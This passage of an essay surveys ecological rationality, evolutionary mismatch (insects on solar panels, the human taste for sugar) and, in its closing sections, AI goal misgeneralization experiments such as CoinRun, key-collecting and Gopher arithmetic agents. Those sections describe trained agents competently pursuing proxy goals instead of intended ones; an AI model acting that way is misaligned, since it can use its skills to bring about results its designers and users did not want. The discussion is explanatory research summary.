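Ignoring base rates lowered performance by only two percentage points when cue accuracy was much steadier than the base rate, but by fifteen when the base rate was much steadier. Longer memories almost always made performance worse because they mixed outdated information with current information. The neural network outperformed every other method when cue accuracy and the base rate both changed every 50 events.

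The simple strategies nearly matched the Bayesian one in the right environments, but they did not beat it on average. The Bayesian strategy was not the best possible, because it included no way to detect a change, and a forecaster who knew how the changes worked could do better. The changes were mild in one respect, since the two events and the two cues stayed the same throughout.

Todd and Goodie argue that real environments often favor reliance on cues. How often it rains depends on many shifting factors, but those factors produce rain through dark clouds, so dark clouds remain a good sign of rain in both wet and dry seasons. Similarly, red spots indicate measles whether the disease is common or rare. This suggests that a cue is more likely to stay reliable when the environment changes if it is directly causally connected to what it indicates. That fits a theorem, cited by Bhui and colleagues,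 that links adapting well to having learned a causal model. Cues that people create for one another are less dependable, especially when the sender gains by misleading the receiver.

People seem to have some sense of this difference. In experiments by Goodie and Edmund Fantino, participants predicted whether a blue or a green rectangle would appear. They neglected base rates when the cue was a color or the name of one, as if they expected the rectangle to match the cue. The neglect disappeared when the cue was a vertical or horizontal line. It also faded in the color version after 1,600 predictions, by which time participants had seen that the base rates were stable.

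### Recent data and coarse rules

A forecaster who can't tell when the environment has changed may do well to rely on the latest data. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It missed much of the swine flu outbreak that began out of season in 2009. Google's engineers added more search terms, and in later years the estimates were too high.

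*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that the share of doctor visits related to flu this week will equal the share in the most recent week with official figures. From 2007 to 2015, the simple rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

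The one-line rule adapts quickly because it uses no older data that could outweigh the new. It works because flu usually changes little in the week or two before official figures arrive, so it would be of little use for forecasting next winter. Search data can still be useful alongside official figures. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that combining Google's estimates with slightly old official figures gave better forecasts than either did alone.

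Recent data can't help with an event that nobody has encountered before. Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam (1985) considered such events in *On the optimality of coarse behavior rules*. A coarse rule gives the same response in many different situations, even when the animal could tell them apart, while a finely tuned rule gives each situation its own response. Fine tuning is at least as good if the animal's model of the world includes every situation that can arise. But in an unforeseen situation, the animal will use the response meant for some familiar situation that it resembles. Under a finely tuned rule this may be a specialized response that suits almost nothing else, whereas a coarse rule gives a response that already had to work across a wide range of situations. Bookstaber later gave the example of the cockroach, which runs from a puff of air, ignores much else that it could sense,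 and has survived in jungles, deserts and kitchens.

This argument explains how ignoring information can help an animal even when the information is freely available. However, we see only the coarse rules of animals that survived. An animal that freezes whenever something large approaches follows a rule as coarse as the cockroach's, and that rule can get it killed on a road. A cockroach also usually loses little by running away when there is no danger. A coarse rule therefore protects an animal only if its one response is tolerable in most of the situations the animal might face.

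### The no-free-lunch theorems

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert helped to develop, no prediction rule beats any other on average across all possible environments. Suppose that an environment is a sequence of four events, each either 0 or 1, and that the first three were 1, 1, 1. Only two sequences begin this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so a forecaster who expects the pattern to continue and one who expects it to break are each right in one of the two. The same holds after any other beginning, so both forecasters are right half the time on average.

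The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible sequences as if each were equally likely, and most long sequences have no useful pattern. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) argues that the theorems therefore depend on a starting assumption under which nobody could learn from experience. Wolpert denies that they make this assumption. Schurz replies that adding up results over all possibilities without weighting them amounts to making it.

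The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any guarantee that a rule will succeed in a new environment unless we assume something about that environment. Bhui and colleagues note that for every assumption an algorithm relies on, there is an environment where that assumption misleads. The theorems don't show that all rules are equally good in our world, where rain follows dark clouds, and they don't rule out transfer between two particular environments that share some structure. The order we have seen so far can't provide a guarantee, because expecting that order to continue is itself a prediction. We accept that prediction for most practical purposes, but it is less reassuring when there are specific reasons to expect a change.

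### Choosing among rules

An agent with several rules might cope with change by switching between them. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn to do this by reinforcement. In their model, a person expects some reward from each strategy, chooses strategies in proportion to these expectations, and revises the expectations after seeing the results. If the expectations for take-the-best and a weighted sum are 30 and 10, the person uses take-the-best three times out of four.

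Learning strategies through reward is slow to respond to change. People expect a strategy that has been rewarded for years to keep working, so they may rarely try a better one. In an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, participants adapted only slowly when the environment changed, as the theory predicts.

Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, accept that simple reinforcement can explain how people adapt when all the problems in an environment are of one type. But they argue that it can't explain how people switch strategies from one problem to the next when the types are mixed. In their account, people learn to predict from the features of a problem how well each strategy will do on it. This makes switching much faster, but it also relies on cues, so a person may confidently pick the wrong strategy when an unfamiliar problem looks like a familiar one.

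Schurz thinks the need to choose between rules creates a dilemma for the study of ecological rationality. People's environments keep changing, so they need some way to select the right rule for each. Following a complete list of instructions of the form "in environment E, use method M" would be a single strategy that was best everywhere. The study of ecological rationality began by denying that there is such a strategy, and the no-free-lunch results imply that no such list can exist. But without fairly general ways of selecting rules, it would be hard to explain why people choose as well as they do.

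Researchers' advice on when to use a simple rule doesn't help much in a new environment. Todd and Gigerenzer advise relying on recognition where its validity is above 0.5. Schurz points out that a person can learn that validity only afterwards and, even where it is above 0.5, should ignore recognition if a better method is available. A defender can reply that a method for choosing between rules only has to work well across the environments people actually meet. That seems right, and Schurz largely agrees, but the method is then fitted to those environments and may fail outside them.

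Schurz's own solution is a selector that comes with a mathematical guarantee. He calls it meta-induction, because it applies learning from experience to methods instead of events. The selector keeps a record of how well each available method has predicted so far and bases its own predictions on theirs. Its simplest form imitates whichever method has the best record. This fails if the methods take turns, so that each one starts to do badly just as the selector adopts it. A safer version predicts a weighted average of what all the methods predict. With m methods and n rounds so far, method i gets a weight proportional to

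exp(η · Sᵢ), where η = √(8 · ln m / (n + 1))

and Sᵢ is the method's total score. A method that keeps falling behind soon has almost no weight.

If each round's score lies between 0 and 1, and the measure of error meets a mild condition, the selector's average score can fall short of the best method's by at most

1.77 · √(ln m / n)

This holds for any sequence of events, even if some methods are designed to mislead the selector. With ten methods, the possible shortfall is about 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000, and it disappears in the long run. Schurz and Thorn suggest that any selector found to do better in certain environments be added to the available methods, with the general selector still applied to the whole set. Wolpert regards meta-induction as one of many "free lunches" that the theorems allow, because the theorems compare methods only in isolation, while meta-induction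 exploits relations among the methods' errors.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound for an agent whose environment has just changed, because it compares the selector only with the best single method over the whole record. Suppose method A scores 0.8 per round and method B 0.6 for the first 1,000 rounds, and then their scores swap. A is 200 points ahead at the change and B gains only 0.2 per round, so B needs another 1,000 rounds to catch up. For most of that time the selector will give nearly all its weight to A and score about 0.6. The guarantee still holds, because after 2,000 rounds A and B have both averaged 0.7 and the selector has averaged about the same. An agent that switched from A to B at the change would have averaged 0.8. Computer scientists have designed selectors that adapt faster, and these can have guarantees that go beyond comparison with the best single method.

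Schurz also stresses that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to choose from. If none of an agent's rules works in the new environment, the selector can only find the least bad of them. The selector also needs feedback on how each method performed. Bhui and colleagues distinguish "kind" learning environments, where feedback is complete and prompt, from "wicked" ones, where it is delayed, partial or misleading. Someone who has one bad experience with an option may avoid it and never discover that it was usually good. Learning from experience also fails when the first mistake is fatal, as when a forager eats a deadly mushroom.

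### How hard it is to fit a toolbox to an environment

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics that evolution has fitted to its environment. Perhaps, then, evolution has already matched rules to situations, so individuals don't have to. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this moves the hard computation from individuals to evolution without making it any easier.

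They describe evolution's task as a search problem. The problem specifies a set of situations, a way of perceiving them, a set of possible actions, and a score between 0 and 1 for how good each action is in each situation. The task is to find a toolbox whose average score reaches some minimum. The toolbox must be fast and may use only a small part of what the agent perceives. The minimum can be far below the best possible score, so the problem remains even if evolution needs only to find something good enough.

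Rich and colleagues prove that fitting a toolbox is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, in which one must pick triples from a list so that every item appears in exactly one chosen triple. It then shows how to turn any case of that problem quickly into a problem of fitting a toolbox. A fast method for fitting toolboxes would therefore solve the triples problem quickly as well.

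The same holds for two rival accounts of the mind, one in which it consists of many specialized modules and one in which it makes the best use of limited computing power. It does not hold for an agent that always maximizes expected utility, because evolution would need to supply only one short program that searches through all the options. Evolution could find that program easily, but the program would take far too long to run.

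Rich and colleagues assume only random mutation, reproduction and selection, so their argument does not depend on evolution calculating or aiming at anything. They argue that random search is subject to the same limits as any other computation, and that adding cultural evolution therefore doesn't help.

A more serious objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. No known method is fast in every conceivable environment, but the environments in which animals evolved may have been easy. Rich and colleagues accept something like this, suggesting that the world must be "friendly" in some way and that evolution probably provided only part of the solution, leaving minds to arrange their own strategies flexibly. They add that calling the world friendly is not yet an explanation, because nobody has specified which features make the problem easy.

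Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) note in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* that even a very simple environment, with 10 cues and 50 decisions, allows about 10^72 toolboxes of heuristics. In their preliminary results, simulated evolution found toolboxes that were good enough for survival but did not make good decisions for their environment. This is weak evidence about real animals, because real evolution has had far more time and far larger populations, but it does show that a rule's survival is poor evidence that it closely fits even the environment where it evolved.

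If a close fit takes a long search to find, a sudden change in the environment may leave animals with badly fitting rules for many generations. The proofs don't establish this because they cover only the search for a toolbox from scratch, and slightly adjusting an existing one might be much easier. How long the old rules stay in use depends on how large the change is, how harmful it is to keep following them, and whether individuals can learn to override them within their lifetimes.

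## Evolutionary mismatch, tested on sugar and other cases

Biologists use the term evolutionary mismatch for the harm that results when an animal keeps following a rule that no longer fits its surroundings. The harm must come from a trait that evolved in one environment and now operates in another, and the trait must not have caused that harm before. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) call the trait T, the ancestral environment in which it evolved E1, and the new environment E2.

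The trait T may or may not have been useful in the original environment, E1. Birds on remote islands, for example, often have no fear of mammals. Perhaps fearless birds did better because they spent less time watching for danger, or perhaps fear decayed through mutation because it made no difference there. In either case, fearlessness becomes a serious handicap when mammals that eat birds arrive.

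To show that a case is real, a researcher needs evidence about:

- the population that evolved in E1 and now lives in E2, since groups within one species can have different histories
- the trait itself, and how offspring inherit it
- what T did for survival and reproduction in E1, and by what mechanism
- what harm T does in E2, and by what mechanism

Few cases have good evidence on every point, and Lloyd and colleagues treat support for a mismatch claim as a matter of degree. Harm usually means leaving fewer descendants, but they also count ill health and suffering. A disease of old age can therefore count as harm even if it barely affects how many children people have.

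Skeptics often dismiss claims of mismatch as "just-so stories," much as critics of Tooby and Cosmides complained that stories about the ancestral past are easy to invent. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis. This reply is fair if the hypothesis can be tested, and some cases are much easier to test than others. One of the easiest involves insects and solar panels.

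### Insects that lay eggs on solar panels

Mayflies and many other insects live in water when young, so adult females have to find water to lay their eggs in, which they do by detecting polarized light. Sunlight vibrates in every direction across its path, but light reflected from a flat water surface vibrates mostly horizontally, and in nature water is by far the strongest source of such light. In *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) give typical thresholds for horseflies and mayflies, which treat a surface as water if it polarizes more than 15% of the light it reflects and the direction of vibration is within 10 degrees of horizontal.

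Dark, smooth artificial surfaces such as asphalt, car roofs and solar panels also meet this test. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that natural waters polarize roughly 30% to 80% of the light they reflect, while some artificial surfaces polarize 95% to 100%. Many aquatic insects prefer whichever surface polarizes light most. This preference may guide them to deeper or calmer water when they choose among ponds and streams, but near a solar farm it leads them to lay their eggs on glass, where the eggs die.

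Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested this explanation in 2010. They measured the light that solar panels reflect and gave wild insects a choice of surfaces. The insects preferred the panels to water and laid eggs on them. The researchers then added white borders, which do not polarize light, and the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. Száz and colleagues estimate that such white lines reduce the energy a panel captures by only about 1%.

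The evidence is unusually complete because E1, the pond environment, still exists, so researchers can observe the trait serving its original function. They can also change the cue and see the behavior change. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports another such test. Its panel covers copied the fine texture of rose petals and so reflected less polarized light. Horseflies and mayflies were hardly attracted to them.

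The reason white lines work is less clear. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that the insects evolved to look for large bodies of water, so they ignore a panel that white lines have divided into small patches. Forgan and colleagues tested this idea beside a river in Virginia, using black trays of oil painted with white lines that either cut the black area into separate pieces or left it connected. Long-legged flies made up 531 of the 810 flies they caught. Painting just 2.2% of a tray white reduced the catch of these flies by 57.6%, but whether the lines divided the black area made no detectable difference. These flies seem to respond to the overall share of the surface that polarizes light. Among the other water-breeding flies, dividing the surface lowered the catch at one level of white paint and raised it at another, which nobody has explained.

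The total damage is also uncertain. *Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* cites an estimate that a ton of aquatic insects can die in one summer day on ten hectares of black plastic sheeting. But Forgan and colleagues describe the effect of solar panels on insect populations as unclear, and some species may be in little danger. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) put polarizing trays beside streams and pools in western Mexico. The trays always attracted only some of the species living nearby. However, 130 of the 136 visitors were males, so the experiment provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

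### When an old threshold becomes harmful

Biologists call cases like the solar panels evolutionary traps, which Robertson and Blumstein (2019) define as harmful behavior that results from rapid ecological change. Typically, the animal still prefers things with a cue that used to accompany something good but now accompanies something bad. National Geographic (2013) gives the example of albatrosses that peck at brightly colored plastic floating on the sea. This response used to bring them food, but now it can fill their guts with trash. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by crawling toward light reflected on the water, but the lamps of beach houses now lead some of them inland, where they die.

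The panels are also a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied a well-known example in herring gulls. Hungry chicks peck at the red spot on their parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

Natural selection could not have prevented this weakness in mayflies. The rules "the more polarization the better" and "the more the better, up to 80%" lead to the same choices on natural waters, because no pond goes much above 80%, so selection could not favor one over the other. The choices differ only when a surface with 95% polarization appears. Raising the insects' minimum threshold would not help either, because any minimum high enough to exclude the panel would also exclude every pond.

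In other traps the cue is ambiguous, and a threshold that used to balance two kinds of mistake no longer does. Signal detection theory describes such choices mathematically. In an example from *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, an animal hears leaves rustle and can't tell whether the cause is a predator, which it should flee, or the wind, in which case it should keep feeding. Its best response depends on the sound, how often predators cause such sounds, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

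Suppose we measure loudness on a scale where wind averages 0 and predators average 2, and both vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The animal flees from any rustle louder than a threshold t. The threshold with the lowest average cost is

t = 1 + ½ · ln[(1 − p) · F / (p · M)]

where p is the share of rustles that predators cause, F is the cost of fleeing from the wind, and M is the cost of failing to flee from a predator. The 1 is the midpoint between the two averages. The threshold falls below it if predators are common or if missing one is very costly.

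Let F be 1 and M be 90. If predators cause one rustle in ten, the best threshold is about −0.15. A nervous animal with this threshold flees from 98% of predators and 56% of gusts of wind. If predators cause one rustle in a thousand, the best threshold is about 2.2. A calm animal with this threshold flees from 42% of predators and about 1% of gusts. The table shows the total loss from each animal's mistakes per 100 rustles in each environment.

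| | Predators cause 1 rustle in 10 | Predators cause 1 rustle in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous animal | 65 | 56 |
| Calm animal | 524 | 7 |

Each animal does much worse than the other in the other's environment. But the calm animal's losses rise from 7 to 524 when predators arrive, while the nervous animal's fall slightly when they leave. The island birds resemble the calm animal and are a clear case of mismatch. The nervous animal is a doubtful case. Its threshold is now far from the best one, but false alarms always caused it losses, and it does slightly better than its ancestors did. The definition compares what T does in E2 with what it did in E1, so a rule can become badly outdated without counting as a mismatch.

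The best threshold may also vary from day to day. *Predicting behavioural responses to rapidly-altered environments*, a 2015 conference abstract, makes it depend on the animal's reserves. A starving animal, for instance, might do better to risk staying at the food. Learning may help some animals adjust, but it can't help a mayfly that lays all its eggs on a panel and soon dies.

A trap can kill many animals without wiping out a population. The model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) suggests that extinction is more likely when existing habitat deteriorates than when people add a new, harmful habitat, and that rapid evolution may save many populations. Solar panels beside a healthy lake are an added habitat, so under this model they are the less dangerous kind of trap.

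### The human taste for sugar

For sugar, T is the liking for sweet tastes. Stephen Wooding, an anthropologist who studies the evolution of taste, explains its probable function in SAPIENS's *Is a “Sweet Tooth” Genetic?*. Sweetness in wild foods indicates sugar, a good source of calories, so a forager could judge from one taste whether a plant was worth gathering and preparing.

There is good evidence that people inherit this liking. Newborns are attracted to sweetness and reject bitterness before anyone can teach them to. Wooding also points to TAS1R2, one of the two genes for the receptor that detects sugar. Most vertebrates have it, but many carnivores, which gain little from tasting sugar, have only a broken remnant. This suggests selection preserved the receptor in animals whose food contained sugar. An animal can taste sugar without liking it, though, so the evidence from newborns is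 more direct.

E1 had sugar, though it is harder to observe than a pond. Frank Marlowe and colleagues (2014) found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, rank honey as their favorite food. By a common estimate, it provides about 15% of their calories. Nearly all foragers in warm climates eat honey, and so do the other great apes when they can get it. The Hadza are a modern people, so their diet is only a rough guide to that of our ancestors, but it shows that a strong liking for sugar can coexist with a limited supply. To get honey, someone has to find the hive, often climb a large baobab tree, and risk being stung.

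Sugar has since become far more abundant. According to the historian Sidney Mintz, the average person in England ate about 4 pounds of sugar a year in 1700, 18 pounds in 1800, and several times that by 1900. A can of cola now contains about 39 grams and takes little effort to get. Sweetness still indicates calories in E2, but many people there already have more calories than they need.

Some of the evidence of harm comes from randomized trials. Lisa Te Morenga, Simonette Mallard and Jim Mann (2012) combined the results of many such trials. When people could otherwise eat as they liked, those who cut down on sugar lost about 0.8 kilograms, and those who ate more gained about the same. When researchers replaced sugar with other carbohydrates with the same number of calories, weight did not change. Sugar therefore seems to affect weight mainly by leading people to eat more calories overall.

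Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler (2024) used the end of sugar rationing in Britain to study longer-term effects. When rationing ended in September 1953, average sugar consumption rose from about 41 grams a day to about 80 within a year. They compared some 60,000 people born shortly before or after the change. People who were under rationing in the womb and in their first years had about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20% lower risk of high blood pressure. Among those who did develop these diseases, diabetes began about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later.

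This is better evidence than a comparison of people who choose different diets, because people did not choose whether they were born before or after September 1953. Other rationing ended at around the same time, but Gracner and colleagues found that consumption of most other foods changed much less. The jump in sugar consumption also suggests that people had wanted more sugar than the ration allowed. But life in a British household on rations differed from life in a forager camp, and parents chose what these children ate. The study shows that more sugar early in life can do lasting harm, which is only one part of the case for mismatch.

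Sugar passes the test, though less clearly than the solar panels. The trait is well established and the harm fairly well so, but researchers have to infer how the trait affected survival in E1. Much of the harm comes after people have had their children, so it may reduce their number of descendants only slightly. The case depends partly on Lloyd and colleagues' decision to count ill health as harm.

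### Learning, thrifty genes and the choice of ancestor

Some critics think such accounts overstate the role of genes. In *Beyond the Paleolithic Prescription* (2013), the anthropologists Bethany Turner and Amanda Thompson argue that people mainly learn their eating habits, starting in the womb. Experiments support this. *Understanding eating interventions through an evolutionary lens* (Ahlstrom, Dinh and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which some mothers drank carrot juice during pregnancy or while breastfeeding. Their babies later made fewer unhappy faces when eating carrot-flavored cereal. Other babies disliked vegetable purees at first but came to like them after eating them for several days.

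Learning of this kind explains why one family likes carrots and another likes cola, but not why newborns everywhere prefer sweet to bitter. Turner and Thompson's argument is therefore strong against the idea that humans have one natural diet, but weaker against the claim that they inherit a liking for sweetness. It is still unclear how much of the excess sugar consumption today comes from that liking and how much from habit, price and advertising.

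Flexible traits can also be mismatched. Lloyd and colleagues discuss the seven-month famine that the German occupation imposed on the Netherlands toward the end of the Second World War. People who were in the womb during it went on to have more diet-related diseases than those born earlier or later. One explanation is that scarcity in the womb used to predict scarcity throughout life, so a fetus that gets little food develops a metabolism suited to scarcity, but these children grew up with plenty. Another possible explanation is that the famine simply damaged their development. The higher rate of disease alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

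Another dispute concerns the "thrifty genes" hypothesis. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that genes for storing energy efficiently had spread because they helped people survive famines, and that they now cause diabetes. The biologist John Speakman objects that if famines had favored such genes strongly for long enough, nearly everyone would have them and would become obese when food was plentiful, yet many people stay thin. He suggests that genes for fatness instead spread by chance, after early humans no longer had to stay lean to escape predators. His objection seems strong against Neel's original proposal, but the sugar case does not depend on thrifty genes. A liking for sweetness could lead people to eat too much even if famine had never shaped how their bodies store fat.

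Researchers also disagree about which past environment should count as E1. Lloyd and colleagues list several candidates for human diets, from the mostly vegetarian food of early primates to the cooked food of later ancestors and the farm produce of the last few thousand years. The anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1998 that researchers look for the "adaptively relevant environment," meaning the features that an adaptation needs to work. Some of these features may still exist, and others may have appeared recently. Lloyd and colleagues find this concept too narrow because it applies only to traits that were useful in the past. Other researchers doubt that humans lag far behind in adapting to a world they built themselves.

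The choice of E1 matters a lot for milk. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar as they grow up, but some human populations in Europe and Africa evolved to keep that ability after they began dairying. Whether milk is new to a person's digestion therefore depends on which ancestors we consider. The choice matters much less for refined sugar, because none of the candidate diets included an unlimited, year-round supply.

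### Traits that go on working

Lloyd and colleagues point out that a trait may also be harmless in a new environment, or even "fortuitously beneficial," but that the term "mismatch" excludes such cases. This definition is fine, but it means that a list of mismatches can't show how often old strategies fail. Suppose that, of 1,000 evolved responses, either 20 or 600 do harm in a new environment. A complete list of mismatches would have 20 entries in the first case and 600 in the second. Every entry on either list would be a failure, so anyone who saw only a few examples couldn't tell which list they came from.

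Some philosophers define mismatch more broadly, as any change in the environment that stops a trait from doing what it was selected to do, whether or not this causes harm. A fear of snakes then counts as mismatched in Ireland, which has no native snakes, even though the Irish are no worse off for it. This broader definition would help only a little, because it still leaves out traits that go on doing what they were selected to do.

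The way researchers find examples adds to the problem. Lloyd and colleagues note that cases often come to attention because of some obvious harm, such as dead insects or heart disease. Researchers are less likely to write about traits that still work in a new environment, such as human eyesight in a library.

Many species do well around people, and some do so well that we call them pests. Feral pigeons descend from rock doves, which nest on cliffs, and now nest on building ledges. Peregrine falcons also nested on cliffs, and some now nest on tall buildings and hunt the pigeons. The old preference for high ledges still leads both birds to reasonably safe places because buildings share the features of cliffs that this preference depends on.

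A list of pests would be biased in the opposite direction. Success can also have other causes. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes that some birds adjust their behavior in urban areas. If a bird thrives in town because it has learned new habits, we can't infer much from its success about how well its old habits work there. A species can also thrive despite a mismatch. Plants and many microbes capture carbon with an enzyme called RuBisCO, which evolved before the atmosphere contained much oxygen. Oxygen reacts with the enzyme in a harmful way, so these organisms evolved other traits that limit the damage. They have lived with this mismatch for a very long time, and nearly all life on Earth depends on them.

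Lists of mismatches may also undercount failures, because some are easy to overlook. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) considers whether animals approach, avoid or ignore something new. An animal that approaches the wrong thing falls into a trap, and people may find its body. An animal that avoids or ignores something useful only misses an opportunity, which is harder to notice. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* notes that avoiding unfamiliar food can handicap an animal as much as having a mouth that cannot eat it.

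To estimate how often old responses fail, researchers would have to choose the responses before knowing how they turned out. They could list every species in a valley before a town is built there, then record how each one responds to the new surfaces, lights and foods. In the Mexican dragonfly experiment, researchers did this on a small scale by counting the species near each site as well as those that visited the trays. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of change studied. For example, pigeons benefit from a town whose buildings have ledges, but not if the ledges are covered with spikes.

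## Losing competence and losing purpose: two ways a strategy can fail

Someone who eats too much sugar and a commuter who meets a closed road are both following rules that used to work, but the rules fail in different ways. The sugar eater is still very good at getting sugar, but getting more of it no longer improves evolutionary fitness. The commuter's usual route no longer leads to work.

A strategy's aim is the outcome it steers toward, and its purpose is the effect that led evolution or training to keep it. A strategy fails through loss of competence when it no longer achieves its aim, and through loss of purpose when it still achieves its aim but doing so no longer serves its purpose.

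Someone who claims that a strategy "succeeds only in its native environment" might mean that the agent would get stuck elsewhere, or that it would still skillfully obtain something that no longer does any good.

| | Result serves the original purpose | Result does not serve the original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy achieves its aim | A falcon finds a high ledge on an office tower, and its chicks are safe there | A person in a rich country gets plenty of sugar and becomes ill |
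| Strategy misses its aim | A child on British sugar rations gets less sugar than she wants and grows up healthier | A commuter meets a closed road and doesn't get to work |

Both cases in the bottom row are losses of competence, but the child benefits from hers, because it can be better to fail to achieve an aim that is out of date.

The table is harder to apply to a mayfly that lays its eggs on a solar panel, because the answer depends on what the mayfly aims at. If it aims at strongly polarized light, it has found what it aimed at and has lost only its purpose. If it aims at water, it has failed to reach it and has lost its competence. Aquatic insects preferred panels to real water when they had the choice, which suggests that they aim at the light. The mayfly also lays its eggs after reaching dry glass. If it were using the light only as a sign of water, we would expect it to stop there,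 as a thirsty traveler who walks toward a mirage stops on reaching dry sand.

### Coins, mazes and keys

AI researchers drew the same distinction when they asked how a trained system will behave in situations that its training left out. In online discussions in 2016, people were already comparing such systems with humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce but who care more about food and love. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) write in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that two works from 2019 were perhaps the first to separate the two failures explicitly. They then produced loss of purpose in experiments, first calling it "objective robustness failure" but later adopting the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), whose *Goal Misgeneralization* added examples.

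The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

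An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed less often, so the coin apparently still had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent, which scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could be aiming to move right or to reach the wall there. In training, both aims led to the same behavior. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. A second part of the system, called the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning of the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence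 of a coin made no clear difference to it. The same training process had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the part that chooses the moves and reaching the wall in the critic.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so nothing had determined which feature mattered.

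Langosco and colleagues trained their key-collecting agent in games with twice as many chests as keys. Each key opened one chest, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the small pictures of keys at the edge of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying. Collecting surplus keys is loss of purpose, but chasing the pictures looks like loss of competence as well, because the agent never reaches them.

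*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to this game with a second scoring rule, which rewards keys as well as chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rules favor much the same behavior. With 10 keys and 3 chests, they usually don't, because long detours for keys are worthwhile only under the second rule. Comparing an agent's scores under the two rules is therefore a way to tell the failures apart. An incompetent agent should score badly under both, while an agent that has lost only its purpose should score badly under the original rule and well under the second.

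### Both failures in one agent

Shah and colleagues showed both failures in a single agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training, an expert partner often visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still navigated the obstacles as well as before, but it followed its partner to the wrong spheres and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included its past rewards and it could in principle have noticed the penalties.

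An agent that gets stuck usually does little harm, while one that has lost its purpose can use all its skills to bring about a bad result. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) considers a system that plans by using one learned part to predict the results of its actions and another to rate those results. Better predictions should reduce loss of competence, but if the ratings are wrong, they can make matters worse by helping the system plan more effectively for the wrong result.

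Loss of purpose also differs from rewarding the wrong thing, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification. The paper notes that both can occur together. The coin game rewarded exactly what its designers wanted, and the agent earned little of that reward when the coin moved. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the wall, an agent that ran to the wall would have scored well, and its behavior would still have served the purpose that training selected it for.

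In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Each shield was used up by destroying one monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. The useless shields resemble the surplus keys, although picking up a shield had never earned the agent a reward.

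Their definition also covers systems that learn without rewards. They gave Gopher, a large language model trained to continue text, ten worked examples of simple sums with two unknowns. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the sum was 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, it responded, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but the examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first."

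Shah and colleagues designed many of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases, like a list of evolutionary mismatches, don't show how common it is.

### Language models with tasks to carry out

Thorstad objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. But a model could still make this mistake even if it can explain why it is one.

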